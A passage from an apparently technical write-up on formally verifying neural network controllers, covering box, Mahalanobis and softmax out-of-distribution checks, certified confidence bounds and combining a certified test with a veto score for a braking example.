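To prove a rule, the tool draws a box around the pixels of the training images that match it and another around their late-layer values. Marabou then tries to rule out each wrong label separately, so it may prove that the network never answers "3" there but fail to prove the same for "8". If any wrong label remains, the tool fixes the late-layer values to those of one training image and tries again. If that also fails, it fixes the pixels too. This last attempt always succeeds, but it proves the property only for that one image. An engineer therefore has to check which attempt produced the proof.

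The rule can also accept inputs outside the proved boxes. For example, a rule that sets only an upper limit on a neuron accepts any value below that limit, however extreme. The tool's runtime command applies the rules, but a sound membership test would have to check the boxes.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, turn box membership into a score by either counting the values that fall outside their ranges or adding up how far outside they are. Both scores use the best-matching box. With the count, the AUROC for a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.94 on very different images and 0.91 on similar ones. For CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, it was 0.88 and 0.77.

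The distance is much easier to verify than the count. For the box $[0,1]\times[0,1]$, the points $(1.3,0.5)$ and $(1000,0.5)$ both have a count of 1, so a check that allows a count of 1 accepts an unbounded set. Their distances are 0.3 and 999. A check that allows a distance of $\tau$ accepts only points whose every coordinate lies within $\tau$ of its range, so a verifier can prove the property on the box

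$$[L_1-\tau,\,U_1+\tau]\times\dots\times[L_d-\tau,\,U_d+\tau],$$

where $L_i$ and $U_i$ are the original limits. One complication is that Yahiaoui and colleagues rescale most of their values to a common length before drawing the boxes. An engineer would also need limits on the original values, because the later layers use those.

### From a Mahalanobis threshold to a box

The same approach works for the Mahalanobis distance. If $\tau$ is the limit on the squared distance, the check accepts late-layer values $v$ that lie in at least one of the ellipsoids

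$$(v-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_c)\le\tau,$$

with one ellipsoid for each class $c$. To find a box around an ellipsoid, write $v-\mu_c=\Sigma^{1/2}w$, which turns the condition into $\lVert w\rVert^2\le\tau$. For any direction $a$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$|a\cdot(v-\mu_c)|=|(\Sigma^{1/2}a)\cdot w|\le\sqrt{\tau\,a^{\top}\Sigma a}.$$

If $a$ points along the $i$-th axis, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{\tau\Sigma_{ii}}$, which is half the width of the box in that direction. For two features with $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.25)$ and $\tau=9.21$, the half-widths are

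$$\sqrt{9.21\times1}\approx3.03,\qquad\sqrt{9.21\times0.25}\approx1.52.$$

This threshold accepts 99% of a class if the class's features follow a bell curve. If a verifier proves the property for the later layers on the box around each class average, the property holds for every input the check accepts, even if the features don't follow a bell curve.

The corners of the box lie outside the ellipsoid, and the proof can fail there. Suppose a class average is $(5,2)$ and a controller brakes whenever $v_1+2v_2-4$ is positive. This expression is 5 at the average but $-1.07$ at the corner $(1.97,0.48)$. The inequality for $a=(1,2)$ shows that the expression can fall by at most $\sqrt{9.21\times2}\approx4.29$ inside the ellipsoid, so it stays above 0.7 there and the controller always brakes. For a single linear layer like this one, the formula gives the exact minimum, so no verifier is needed. With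 more layers, the engineer can give the verifier extra limits from the same inequality, including limits on the differences between adjacent neurons.

The box becomes very loose when there are many features. For 512 features that follow a bell curve, accepting 95% of a class requires a $\tau$ of about 566, so the box extends 24 standard deviations from the average in every direction. The values recorded from 50,000 training images would extend only a little over four standard deviations. A better design accepts an input only if it passes the Mahalanobis check and lies in the box of recorded values, so the verifier only has to handle the smaller box.

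### Why a softmax threshold gives no such box

A check that requires a softmax probability of at least $1-\tau$ for label $k$ accepts the logits that satisfy

$$f_k-\log\sum_{j\ne k}e^{f_j}\ \ge\ \log\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}.$$

With two labels, logits of 4 and 1 give the first label a probability of 0.95, and so do logits of 1,004 and 1,001. The set of logits that a confidence threshold accepts is therefore unbounded, and no finite box can contain it. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the threshold does define a box on the softmax probabilities, but no layers remain after the softmax to verify.

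The accepted set is usually unbounded in the input space too. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, cite a proof that almost all ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. A softmax threshold therefore accepts some inputs arbitrarily far from that data.

### Proofs about the score itself

Meinke and Hein changed the classifier so that its confidence provably falls far from the data. They fit one density to familiar images and another to a large, varied collection that stands for everything else. Where the second density is much higher, the classifier gives all $M$ labels nearly the same probability. With both sources weighted equally, no label gets more than

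$$\frac1M\Big(1+(M-1)\,\frac{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}{p(x\mid\text{other})}\Big).$$

Both densities are sums of bell curves, and the curves for the other images are always wider, so the ratio of the familiar density to the other density shrinks to zero far from the curves' centres. For example, if each input is a single number, each density could be one curve centred at 0, with standard deviation 1 for familiar inputs and 2 for the rest. At a distance of 5 from the centre, the ratio is about 0.00017, so with ten labels the confidence is at most 10.02%.

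The bound extends to a whole ball of radius $R$. The calculation uses the smallest distance between a point in the ball and the centre of each familiar curve, and the largest such distance for each of the other curves. The resulting ratio is at least as large as the true ratio anywhere in the ball.

For each of five image datasets, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and computed the largest ball around each in which their classifier's confidence stays within 10% of an even split. They then attacked other detectors by searching the same balls for images that scored as more familiar than the median real image. These attacks succeeded against the Mahalanobis score in every ball on all five datasets, although that score had separated unaltered noise from real images with an AUROC of at least 0.94. A detector trained on such attacks resisted nearly all of them but came with no guarantee.

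The guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly on most datasets, though on CIFAR-100 the error rate was 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for an ordinary network. The guarantee also covers easy cases such as pure noise, which no camera produces. Measured results were weaker for unfamiliar photographs, and the modified CIFAR-100 classifier separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.80.

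*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) provides certificates for standard detectors by first passing the image through a model that removes noise. It criticises ProoD, an earlier certified method, for low certified accuracy, dependence on extra datasets and difficulty with larger networks.

These certificates prove that a detector rejects certain unfamiliar inputs, so those inputs lie outside the accepted set $A$. They don't show that the property holds for the inputs in $A$, which requires a separate proof about the network's outputs.

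### Permission from the exact test, vetoes from the score

A system can use both checks if the exact test alone can grant permission and the score can only withdraw it. The accepted set is then

$$A=C\cap S_\tau\subseteq C\subseteq P.$$

The proof still holds, as it does for any test that accepts only part of $C$. It holds even if the score is badly trained, controlled by an attacker or random. Engineers can refit the score every day without repeating a proof, provided that its program can't alter the input or the network. If the score program crashes or misses its deadline, the system should reject the input.

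A check that also accepts familiar-looking inputs outside the certified regions accepts $C\cup S_\tau$ and loses the guarantee. In the braking example, it would accept $(23,17)$. The two-stage check rejects this input and accepts only $(12,21)$ of the original four inputs.

The score can still catch faults that the property doesn't cover, such as the stuck distance sensor. But an extra check doesn't always help. Henzinger and colleagues tried combining their boxes with a softmax threshold to detect novel images and found no combination that was clearly better.

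The score reduces availability. If coverage is $\kappa$ and the score rejects a share $\rho$ of the inputs in $C$, the network acts on a share $\kappa(1-\rho)$ of all inputs. With 90% coverage and $\rho=5\%$, this is 85.5%. A poorly fitted score rejects far more inputs. The three discs in the braking example contain only about 8% of the certified area, so the score would reject the rest.

Extra rejections can also make the system less safe, because the fallback can fail. If the fallback fails on 0.5% of the inputs it receives, sending it another 4.5% of all inputs adds failures on about 0.02% of all inputs, or roughly one in 4,400. The score has to prevent more failures than that to be worth having.

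Frequent switching is a further problem for a controller that acts 50 times a second. If the score rejected 5% of steps at random, control would pass to the fallback two or three times a second. Keeping the fallback on for a second after each rejection would stop this without affecting the proof, but the network would act on only about 8% of the steps in $C$, since $0.95^{50}\approx0.08$. With a rejection rate of 0.1%, it would act on about 95%. Real rejections tend to come in runs, which reduces the loss, but the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar inputs, is still much too strict for a veto at this speed.
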